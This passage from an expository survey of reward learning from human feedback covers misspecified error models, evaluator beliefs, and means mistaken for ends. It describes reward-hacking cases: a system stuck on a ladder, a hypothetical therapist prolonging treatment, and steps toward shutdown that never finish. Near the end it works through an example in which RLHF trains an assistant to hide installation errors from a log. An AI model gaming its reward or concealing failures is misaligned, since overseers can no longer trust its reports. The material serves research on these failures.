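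| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Flawless demonstrations | Almost everything except which actions are best |
| Noisy demonstrations | Bonuses that cancel out, and how reward divides between chance outcomes |
| Flawless comparisons | At least the overall scale, and in some environments most of the sizes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole behaviours | Bonuses that cancel out |
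| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing that can actually happen |

The results in the noisy rows apply when errors follow a known formula of the Bradley–Terry type. None of these kinds of feedback determines the reward for events that never occur.

The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same decision. If a robot will stay in the same house and its training finds the best policy, most kinds of feedback are good enough. Even flawless demonstrations are enough, because the robot only needs to identify the best actions. In practice, training often doesn't find the best policy, so how the reward function ranks the other policies also matters. Noisy demonstrations also determine that ranking.

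The ambiguity can become harmful when the owner moves house. Suppose the new doorstep is lower and the robot spills coffee only a quarter of the time. If the owner dislikes spills, each crossing now loses 2.5 points on average. If the robot learned the opposite division, it will expect to lose 7.5 points and may take a long detour to avoid a clean crossing. A stranger reward function, with −215 for a spill and +205 for a clean crossing, also averages −5 in the old house but +100 in the new one, so the robot might cross the doorstep all day.

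Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the odds of an action's outcomes differ in a new environment, a reward function learned from demonstrations could give that action any average reward there. The proof requires that rewards can depend on how an action turned out. Noisy comparisons of short clips avoid the problem because an evaluator can directly compare a spill with a clean crossing.

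### Why a noisy judge can reveal more than a flawless one

Ambiguity usually does little harm in a fixed environment, but flawless comparisons are an exception. Suppose a robot can take a route that always stains the rug, or one that leaves the rug clean but has a 20% chance of breaking the cup. The owner scores a clean delivery 4 and a stained one 2. The risky route averages 3.2 if a broken cup scores 0, which makes it the better choice, but −16.8 if a broken cup scores −100. A flawless evaluator would rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the robot could not learn which route to take from comparisons between them.

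An evaluator's mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) study a system that can choose which evaluator to ask. Suppose the system already knows that going round the rug is better, and wants to know whether the gap is 2 points or 3. A flawless evaluator would choose the way round every time in both cases. An evaluator with a rationality coefficient of 1 would choose it about 88 times in 100 if the gap is 2, and about 95 times if it is 3. A more careful evaluator, with a coefficient of 4, would err about once in 3,000 judgements at a gap of 2 and once in 163,000 at a gap of 3. A hundred answers from the more careful evaluator would almost certainly be unanimous in both cases, so the system would learn more about the gap from the less careful one.

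Barnett and colleagues prove that a system that asks enough random questions will settle on the true reward if each evaluator's coefficient is known, finite and above zero. The last two conditions exclude evaluators who never err and those who answer at random.

They also simulated a restaurant recommender with 21 artificial evaluators, whose coefficients ran from 0 to 4. Before each of 100 questions, the program calculated which evaluator's answer would probably improve its estimate most, and asked that one. This method worked better than always asking the most rational evaluator. The program tended to start with careful evaluators, whose answers quickly showed which of two restaurants was better, and then move on to noisier ones, whose answers showed by how much. But the artificial evaluators followed the formula exactly, so the experiment does not show that human mistakes are equally informative.

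Mistakes are informative because they become rarer as the gap grows. An evaluator who picked the worse option one time in ten, however large the gap, would reveal no more than a flawless one. The system also has to know the coefficient to work out the gap. If 88% of answers favour the way round, the gap could be 2 with a coefficient of 1, or 1 with a coefficient of 2.

### What happens when the error model is slightly wrong?

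No simple formula describes human errors exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) cite evidence that data from people differ detectably from data generated from the standard error models. They ask which mistakes in an error model do no harm.

They count two reward functions as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens exactly when the functions differ only by bonuses that cancel out, by how reward is divided between chance outcomes, and by multiplication by a positive number. A wrong model of a person's errors is safe if the person behaves just as the model would predict for some reward function equivalent to their own.

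Suppose the learner assumes a coefficient of 1, but the evaluator's coefficient is 3. The evaluator's answers look like those of someone with a coefficient of 1 whose rewards are three times as large. The learner therefore infers rewards three times too big, but their ranking stays the same, so the mistake is harmless.

A learner can introduce a bias when it combines answers from two unbiased evaluators. Suppose one has a coefficient of 3 and compares clips that differ only in how long the robot takes, while the other has a coefficient of 1 and compares clips that differ only in stains. If the learner assumes a coefficient of 1 for both, it will infer a penalty of 3 points per step instead of 1, but still infer a penalty of 4 for a stain. The two extra steps round the rug then seem to carry a penalty of 6 points, more than the 4 for a stain, so the robot drives across the rug.

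This first analysis treats a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between two reward functions, from 0 when they rank all policies alike to 1 when they rank them in exactly the reverse order. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking, and two sets of tiny rewards can be almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders. They use this distance to work out which departures from an error model keep the error in the learned reward below a given limit, and conclude that a very mild mistake in the error model can lead to a very large error in the reward.

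Their results concern demonstrations, but the same thing can happen with comparisons. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for breaking a vase and 1 point for each extra step, so it should walk six extra steps to save the vase. Evaluators compare clips that differ only in whether the vase breaks, or only by a single step. They follow the Bradley–Terry formula, except that 2% of their answers are random, which the learner doesn't know. The clip with the intact vase wins about 99% of the time. The formula gives more than 99.99% for a gap of 10 points, so the learner infers that breaking the vase loses only 4.6 points. Its estimate for a step hardly changes, at 0.98 points. Six extra steps would then lose 5.9 points, more than the learner's estimate for the vase, so the robot breaks the vase.

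Christiano and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by assuming that a tenth of their evaluators' answers were random. But the assumed rate has to be about right. In the vase example, a learner that assumed 10% could predict a win rate of at most 95%, so it would keep raising the penalty for the vase without limit to explain a clip that wins 99% of the time.

Other mistakes in the model can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that wrongly guessing which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic. All these results concern what someone can guarantee. A system with a wrong error model may still learn what its trainers wanted, as the backflipping robot did, but the people who rely on it need some way to check.

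### Evaluators who answer backwards

An evaluator might press the wrong button every time, perhaps because he thinks he should mark the worse clip. Once someone notices the mistake, his answers are as informative as anyone else's. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) presents a method that can use such answers. It replaces the rationality coefficient in the Bradley–Terry formula with a trust value for each evaluator. The system learns these values along with the rewards, and they can be negative.

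The system follows an evaluator's answers when its trust in them is positive, mostly ignores them when trust is near zero, and reverses them when trust is negative. In one experiment, five simulated evaluators trained a simulated robot to walk. With two reliable evaluators and three who answered at random, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one of the random evaluators with one who answered backwards raised the score to 533. At 500 comparisons, the same swap helped in three of the four mixtures of evaluators where Hosseini and colleagues could test it, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

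It is hard to tell from evaluators' answers which of them are answering backwards. Suppose three evaluators choose the way round the rug 88% of the time, and a fourth chooses the direct route 88% of the time. Two explanations predict exactly these answers. One is that the way round is better by 2 points, and the fourth evaluator is answering backwards (a trust of −1, while the others have a trust of 1). The other is that the direct route is better by 2 points, and the first three are answering backwards.

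Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons link all the behaviours and the evaluators overlap enough, unlimited feedback determines the rewards and trust values up to a few changes. Once the largest trust value is fixed at 1 or −1, only the overall sign and a constant added to every reward remain undetermined. The constant is harmless, but a system with the wrong sign would pursue the opposite of what people want. Appealing to simplicity failed in Nadia's case because of the same sign ambiguity.

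The method settles the sign by majority vote. It starts with equal trust in every evaluator and zero reward for everything, so the first adjustment follows whichever side has more evaluators. Later adjustments raise the trust placed in those who agree with that majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable evaluators and one who answered backwards, the system always found the right sign, but it never did when only one was reliable and three answered backwards.

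Starting with rewards at zero matters as well as the majority. When the system started with large random rewards, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs with three reliable evaluators, because it tended to treat evaluators as reliable if they agreed with its initial rewards. Hosseini and colleagues also tested groups of ten evaluators, with every possible mix of reliable, random and backwards ones. When rewards started at zero, the system was right about 99% of the time if reliable evaluators outnumbered backwards ones, and close to chance if the two were equal in number.

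The method also worked on simulated robots. When one of four evaluators answered backwards, a robot arm trained with the method swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts. A system given the true reward succeeded in 100%, and the best rival method succeeded about half as often as this one. The proof does not cover these experiments, because the evaluators never judged the same pairs. The method also gives each evaluator a single trust value, which cannot describe someone who is good at judging stains but bad at judging delays.

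More importantly, the vote works only if most evaluators are right. Suppose three evaluators watch the video that hides the stain and a fourth is standing in the room. If they judge only routes like these, the system will treat the fourth evaluator's answers as backwards and reverse them, even though they are the only accurate answers it has.

The vote would be unnecessary if the trainers had an outside anchor, meaning a fact they already know about which outcome is better. For example, knowing that a delivered cup is better than a smashed one would be enough to fix the sign for everything the comparisons connect to that fact. Hosseini and colleagues leave such anchors to future work. Because the fact must come from outside the feedback, it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

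### What recovery requires

A person's values, if she has settled ones, can be recovered from feedback under these conditions:

- Someone supplies an assumption about how her values lead to her behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that neither the behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations can supply it.
- The reward functions that still fit the feedback all lead to the same decisions where the system will be used. Skalse and colleagues show that this often holds in a fixed environment and can fail when the odds change.
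- Where decisions depend on the size of a gap as well as its direction, the evaluator's mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, in a way the learner knows. This is what makes noisy evaluators informative in the work of Barnett and colleagues.
- Any mistake in the error model has the same effect as a harmless change in the rewards, or Skalse and Abate's limits show that the resulting error is small enough.
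- If some evaluators may be answering backwards, a reliable majority or a fact from outside the feedback fixes the overall sign, which Hosseini and colleagues prove that comparisons alone leave open.

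## Does feedback express what people want or what they expect to lead to it?

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe an AI assistant that learns Alice's likes and dislikes by watching her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

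Alice is rested and well informed, and she would choose the same tomorrow, so her choice is sound feedback. But the assistant can still misread it, because people choose some things as ends, which they want for their own sake, and others as means, which they expect to lead to an end. In reinforcement learning terms, an end has reward and a means has anticipated value.

In chess, what a player wants is easy to distinguish from what she expects to lead to it. As Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, we can give a win 1 point, a loss −1 and every other position 0, and a player protects her queen only because it helps her win. But an observer who saw only which positions she preferred might conclude that she valued the queen for its own sake.

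### Three models of a choice

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability, but it doesn't specify what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by the reward collected during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed scoring each clip by how well the system acted. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed a score that adds the reward the evaluator expects after the clip ends to the reward collected during it.

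| Model | Score of a clip | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | Reward during the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)] | How close the actions came to the best ones available |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | Reward during the clip, plus reward expected afterwards |

sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and s_T is the clip's final state. V\*(s) is the expected value of state s if the system acts as well as possible from then on, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected value if it first takes action a. The advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues reverse the sign of the summed advantages and call the result regret. The V in the last row has no star because it is the evaluator's own estimate, which may be wrong.

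The robot with the cup shows how much these models can differ. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for delivery. In one clip, it starts one step from the kitchen, moves one step away and comes back. In the other, it starts in the living room and takes the first two steps of the direct six-step route. Both clips have a return of −2, but the anticipated value is 9 where the first clip ends and 6 where the second ends.

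| Model | Wandering by the kitchen | Setting off from the living room | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Either, 50% each |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | Setting off, 88% |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 + 9 = 7 | −2 + 6 = 4 | Wandering, 95% |

An evaluator who thinks about how well the robot is behaving will choose the second clip, and one who thinks about how soon the cup will arrive will choose the first. Only someone who ignores everything outside the two clips would be indifferent. If both clips start from the same place, nothing happens by chance, and the evaluator's estimates are correct, the last two models make the same prediction.

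Knox and colleagues use two clips of a car to illustrate the problem with partial return. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes an almost certain crash with a scrape. Only the scrape loses points during the clip, so partial return favours the clip in which the car is about to crash.

The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins before the clip ends, the partial return is high, but the advantage of buying the ticket is still negative because it was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which one they judge.

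To find out which model fits better, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare clips of a delivery vehicle crossing a grid of different road surfaces. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return, and the rewards inferred with it led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. However, the study tested only one task, in which anyone can see what good driving looks like. The regret model assumes that evaluators recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they are not experts.

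Partial return has another weakness in tasks that can vary in length. If we add 2 points to every step, the robot earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But the robot now earns more the longer it takes, so its best plan is never to deliver the cup. Knox and colleagues saw learning from partial return fail catastrophically in such tasks until they added a stopgap. Regret avoids the problem because the extra points change which actions are best, and therefore the predicted choices.

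Even so, partial return is still commonly used. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes its appeal to how simple it makes learning a reward and how much research already builds on it. The choice between partial return and regret may also matter less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues show that the two make identical predictions when both clips start from the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. A single answer to a single question comes close to meeting these conditions, but a long conversation does not, because each answer affects what the user says next.

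### Which models need the evaluator to be right about the world?

Unlike partial return, the other two models depend on the evaluator's beliefs about what will happen next. A false belief does more damage under one of these two models than under the other.

In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. An evaluator prefers a clip in which it moves towards the left edge, because she believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. The edge is actually a wall. A system that learns by cumulative advantage, models the wall correctly and assumes that she knows about it can explain her choice only by wrongly inferring that she wants something at the left edge.

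With the bootstrapped return, the system jointly learns a reward for each action and a value for the state in which each clip ends. The value captures her optimism about the left-hand edge, and the reward still reflects only her desire for the treasure.

The system can separate what people want from what they expect to lead to it because reward counts throughout a clip and anticipated value counts only at the end. For example, Alice could compare two weeks of meals, one with vegetables and one with ice cream, that leave her in the same state of health. Whatever she believes about diet, she then expects the same future after either week, so anticipated value cancels out of the comparison. If she picks the ice cream, she was eating the vegetables as a means to health.

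Marklund and Van Roy prove that if any reward and value together fit all of an evaluator's choices between clips, that reward ranks futures as she does, even if she is completely wrong about how the world works. The proof assumes that some reward function captures what she wants from whole futures. It also assumes that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it, and that in these imagined futures the effects of any clip eventually wear off.

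They tested the method on two simulated evaluators who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could walk out through a wall and come in on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward from both sets of answers. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was slower when the evaluator's expectations differed more from square to square, and faster when both clips ended on the same square.

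They also worked out what happens when the system is wrong about how the evaluator chooses. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons will still give the system a reward that matches the evaluator's goals. In the middle row, they assume the system knows how the environment really works.

| How the evaluator chooses | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
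|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage | If her beliefs are correct | If her beliefs are correct | If her beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, because a system that uses it can learn that the evaluator's expectations don't affect her choices, if they don't. In the bottom-left entry, where the usual method is applied to people who look ahead, the learned reward depends on which clips the evaluator happens to see. For example, one action might earn nothing and another half a point. If the evaluator mostly sees the first in clips with a promising ending and the second in clips with a bad one, the system can learn that the first action is better, even if all her expectations are correct.

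### Reading anticipated value as reward

Marklund and colleagues show how severe this problem can be. In their theorem, evaluators choose by bootstrapped return, but the system assumes they choose by partial return. Each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the states to one another, and the system has unlimited data. The system then learns a reward that is exactly the evaluator's anticipated value, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

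Two single steps from the same state differ only in where they end, and the evaluator picks the one that ends with better prospects. A system that assumes the evaluator compares partial returns can only attribute this preference to the reward for the final state. With longer clips, it learns some blend of reward and anticipated value.

For the robot with the cup, the spot one step from the kitchen has an anticipated value of 9. If the robot had learned this 9 as a reward, it would receive 9 for every moment it stood there. Delivering the cup would end these rewards, so the robot would stay at that spot for as long as it could.

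This mistake can do harm, even though rewards for getting closer to a goal tend to guide a system there. Some bonuses for progress are harmless, such as the hallway bonus that the robot loses when it leaves. Advantage has the same structure. When nothing happens by chance, the advantage of a step is its reward, plus the anticipated value of the new position, minus the anticipated value of the old one. Raw anticipated value doesn't subtract the old position's value, so the robot can collect it again and again.

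A system that mistakes advantage for reward should therefore do better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), by Knox and several of the same co-authors, examines that mistake. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary of its results, the best policies stay the same if the system has learned the advantage exactly, but systems that learned it only approximately did poorly in a set of tasks that come to an end.

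### A small error with a large effect

Marklund and colleagues reduce the problem to three states. The system earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 point per step in the intermediate state, and earns a large reward in the goal state. It can choose to move or stay. Trying to move out of the common state usually fails. When it succeeds, the system reaches the intermediate state, and another move always takes it from there to the goal. After the goal, it always returns to the common state.

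These figures are calculated from this example, using a reward of 20 for the goal and a 1-in-100 chance of leaving the common state on each try. A system that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It loses 1 point in the intermediate state and gains 20 at the goal, so it earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. No policy earns more per step, and the worst policy, which is to enter the intermediate state and stay there, loses a point at every step.

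Now suppose the learned reward is right about the common state and the goal but gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1, because evaluators liked seeing the system get there.

| Policy | True average per step | Average by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

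The learned reward makes staying in the intermediate state look almost five times as good as moving on. So the system stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible. The learned reward was wrong about only one state, by 2 points on a scale that runs to 20.

An even smaller error would have been enough. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state makes the system stay. Because the anticipated value of that state is 18.6 points higher than that of the common state, a learned reward made up of 93% true reward and 7% anticipated value would lead to the worst policy.

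Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed share of anticipated value in the learned reward, however small, can leave the system with −1 per step. This happens if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. If the learned reward is pure anticipated value, the goal's reward does not need to be large. With a 1-in-100 chance of leaving, the system stays in the intermediate state whenever the goal's true reward is above about 1.01, which is barely more than the 1 it must exceed for the trip to be worth making.

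A large reward that comes once in 102 steps adds little to the average, so a small reward at every step can easily add more. Making the goal more attractive doesn't help a system that learns from anticipated value, because a better goal also raises the anticipated value of the intermediate state.

### When does treating means as ends do harm?

Marklund and colleagues pick out two properties of an environment that make it sensitive to this mistake:

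- Some states have a high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high anticipated value and the system can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

They proved their theorem about small shares only for the three-state example, and they leave a result for environments with these two properties to future work. They also think an exact weighted mix of reward and anticipated value is too neat a description of what real systems learn. So the theorem shows that a slight confusion can be disastrous, but not how often this happens.

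Their hypothetical case of an AI therapist has both properties. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands or check locks repeatedly. In one common treatment, the therapist asks the patient to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then for increasingly long periods. Professionals who compare transcripts of sessions would probably prefer those in which the patient manages to resist, and a system could learn to treat each short success as a goal in itself. Because a cured patient stops coming and so provides no further reward, the system's best plan would be to keep asking for one-minute successes forever. A developer who noticed this fault could correct it, but the system might then treat some other intermediate step as the goal.

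If a person wants a system to shut itself down, each step towards shutdown has anticipated value. A system that had learned to treat those steps as rewarding might keep taking them without ever shutting down, because it could get no more reward once it was off.

The best-known real example comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues take the case from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). That paper, a sequel to Christiano and colleagues' work, combined comparisons with demonstrations by people who knew the games. Such failures persisted only when the team stopped collecting feedback, froze the learned reward and trained a new system on it from scratch. The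 predicted reward then rose while the game score collapsed.

The ladder example shows what a system does when it has learned to treat a means as an end, but it is weaker evidence that human evaluators taught it to. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward from the most successful of several runs, and they had only one run per game with human judgements. The feedback behind the frozen reward therefore probably came from a program that read the game's score, which has no expectations to express. The network may have assigned reward to the ladder because the ladder often appeared on screen shortly before a reward.

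The human evaluators in the same experiments provide better evidence. The researchers had told these contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues expected this to encourage useful exploration, but it created what they call "reward pits", in which the system got stuck repeating pointless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the evaluator also marked down clips in which the character died, though the game takes off no points for dying.

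Human feedback was clearly worse than the program's in three of the nine games: Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues blame attempts to reward progress, along with the sensitivity of Montezuma's Revenge to labelling errors. But human feedback was better in Beamrider, probably because it rewarded progress, as it had in Christiano and colleagues' driving game. Whether rewarding progress helps or hurts may depend on whether the player gains by stopping short of the goal. A driver who passes one car can go straight on to the next, so stopping short gains little. It may gain more in Montezuma's Revenge, where there is only one key at the end of the ladder.

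### Feedback that depends on what the learner did before

Evaluators who look ahead must imagine what the system will do next, and those who judge how well it is doing need a standard for comparison. Both may rely on how the system has behaved so far, in which case the same action can get different feedback at different stages of training.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog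 avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

The dog was in fact following a script. On its first two walks it behaved as the worker had been told it would, and on the third it always took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the third walk, since that step was the same for everyone.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
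|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Workers who had seen the dog trample the green squares tended to praise the detour, while the other two groups tended to punish it. Both of those groups differed clearly from the first, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback is better understood as an action's advantage over the learner's current behaviour than as a reward. If three actions have long-run values of 1, 2 and 3, and the learner nearly always takes the worst, then the middle action is an improvement of about 1 and the trainer praises the learner for it. Once the learner has mastered the best action, the middle one is worse than usual by 1 and the trainer scolds the learner for it. As the learner takes the best action more often, that action becomes less of an improvement on the learner's usual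 behaviour, and the praise for it fades to nothing.

The experiment fits this account only roughly. A dog that took the detour on all three walks had neither improved nor got worse, so under it the dog should have received feedback of about zero, but it received the harshest feedback of all. The workers may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with both its past behaviour and the route they wanted.

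A trainer may stop praising a good habit because the learner has acquired it. A learning system that treats such feedback as a fixed reward may then drop the habit, because the reward for it has fallen. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier method unlearned a behaviour for this reason. Other researchers had found that systems which treat praise as reward learn to go round in circles, because they receive praise for the same good step on every lap.

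Their own method, COACH, does not learn a reward. It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback. Fading praise does no harm, since zero feedback leaves the behaviour as it is. They prove that if the feedback equals the advantage over the current policy, the method settles on a policy that no small change would improve. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

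Comparisons offer some protection against this kind of drift. When two clips start from the same place, the evaluator's initial expectations are the same for both and cancel out. But her comparison still depends on what she expects to happen after each clip, and therefore on how capable she thinks the system is.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators' answers depend on how they think the system will perform after training. Its example is a short road along the edge of a cliff, which is the best route for a driver who never slips but worse than the long way round for a clumsy one. An evaluator who prefers the cliff road because she expects perfect driving may train a car that tries to follow it and goes over the edge. Her mistake is about what the car will do later,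 since she has seen everything it did and has no false beliefs about that.

Their model keeps the form of the regret model but replaces the best possible policy with the one the evaluator expects:

score of a clip = Σ γᵗ A^π(sₜ, aₜ)

Here A^π is the advantage of an action if the system then follows π, the policy the evaluator expects it to have, and γ is the weight on later rewards. Knox and colleagues' model is the special case in which the evaluator expects the system to act optimally.

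According to Dandekar and colleagues, the evaluator should expect perfection only if the system can achieve it. Otherwise, the most useful answers are those that lead to the best policy possible from training on the given clips. The researchers also show that, in a simplified setting, if her estimate of one action's long-run value is off by δ, the trained policy falls short by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This setting assumes that every comparison is between single steps, the evaluator makes no random errors and the trained policy obeys all her answers. When γ is 0.99, the limit is a hundred times her error, so it doesn't rule out serious harm.

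They simulated a less idealised case, in which a robot moved on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs worth −200. Some fraction of the robot's moves were random, and a simulated evaluator had a belief about this fraction. When no moves were random, an evaluator who knew this trained a robot with an average return of 7.9, while one who thought half the moves were random got 3.5. When half the moves were random, the evaluator who knew this did best, with −7.4, and the one who expected no random moves got −8.5 because her robot walked too close to the cliffs. But when one move in ten was random, the evaluator who expected none got 3.1, while the one with the correct belief got 1.5.

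The simulations show that such beliefs could matter. To test whether they affect real people's answers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants online and asked them to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each of 15 pairs, both videos showed legal driving along the same path, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, a third of the participants watched the car overtake safely and obey the rules, a third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

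Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants and evened out the groups. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

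This is modest evidence. The analysis used only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident, and it left out over 40% of the people recruited. The crash video might also have made people more cautious about driving in general, without changing what they thought this car could do. Participants who saw the crash wrote more critical comments about the car's abilities, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out general caution.

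If beliefs about ability do shape people's answers, the bootstrapped return could in principle handle them as it handles the evaluator's belief about the wall. Marklund and Van Roy let the evaluator's expectations rest on any picture of how the system will behave, even a mistaken one, so her doubts about its driving would go into the anticipated value instead of the reward. This could not help the robot on the grid, because its training method turned the evaluator's answers directly into a policy without first working out what she wanted. Marklund and Van Roy have tried their method only on simulated evaluators whose choices followed the model exactly.

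## What happens when the evaluator cannot see or understand what was done?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI asked people to judge videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how the evaluators sometimes approved of the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball but misjudged whether it had.

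An evaluator can make this mistake because she didn't see part of the behaviour, or because she saw all of it and didn't understand it. A second camera might have helped with the robot hand, but a fuller view would not help someone who reads every line of a program and misses a security hole.

### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of what a system does. She forms a belief about what could have happened, with a probability for each possibility, and judges the behaviour by its average return under that belief:

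credited return = Σ (probability she gives to a possibility) × (its true return)

She is otherwise an unusually good evaluator. Her values are settled, she averages correctly, and her errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats the credited return as the true return.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant sets up a computer's graphics card. It first installs the drivers and can then try to install a toolkit called CUDA, but that installation may fail. The evaluator sees only a log, and the assistant can add a short instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure can lose more because the evaluator may also object to the hiding. In the figures below, this extra penalty is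 1 point.

When the log shows the driver installation but nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant didn't try to install CUDA or tried and hid the failure. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely.

| What the assistant did after installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Credited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 |
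| Failed and showed the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped without trying | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

Hiding a failure lowers the true return by 1 point but raises the return the evaluator credits by 2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an assistant that shows its errors earns 3.5 points on average. One that hides them earns 3, but the evaluator credits it with 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors.

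A more suspicious evaluator might not prevent this. If she thought there was an 80% chance that a log showing no errors hid a failure, she would give it 1 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.8 points, still better than the −4 for an error she can see. Hiding an error scores worse than showing it only when she puts the chance above 5/6, or about 83%.

That much suspicion would be justified once the assistant had learned the trick, because it would then always try to install CUDA, and a silent log would always mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues note that if an evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, the credit she gave would be right on average, but they consider this unrealistic. The evaluator in the example can't tell from a silent log whether it hides a failure, though she could find out by having someone inspect the computer.

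### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with the truly best one. They average the evaluator's overestimates and underestimates separately over everything each policy does, and define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation: the selected policy looks better to the evaluator than the best one, and she overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the selected policy is really worse than the best one, and she underestimates it less.

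The assistant that hides its errors is a case of deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates it by 1.5 points on average, but she rates the assistant that shows its errors correctly. "Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically produces false beliefs, whether or not the assistant intends this.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends his whole weekly hour with his adviser on the details of what he did. He could have explained his work in 15 minutes. The longer account leaves the adviser better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

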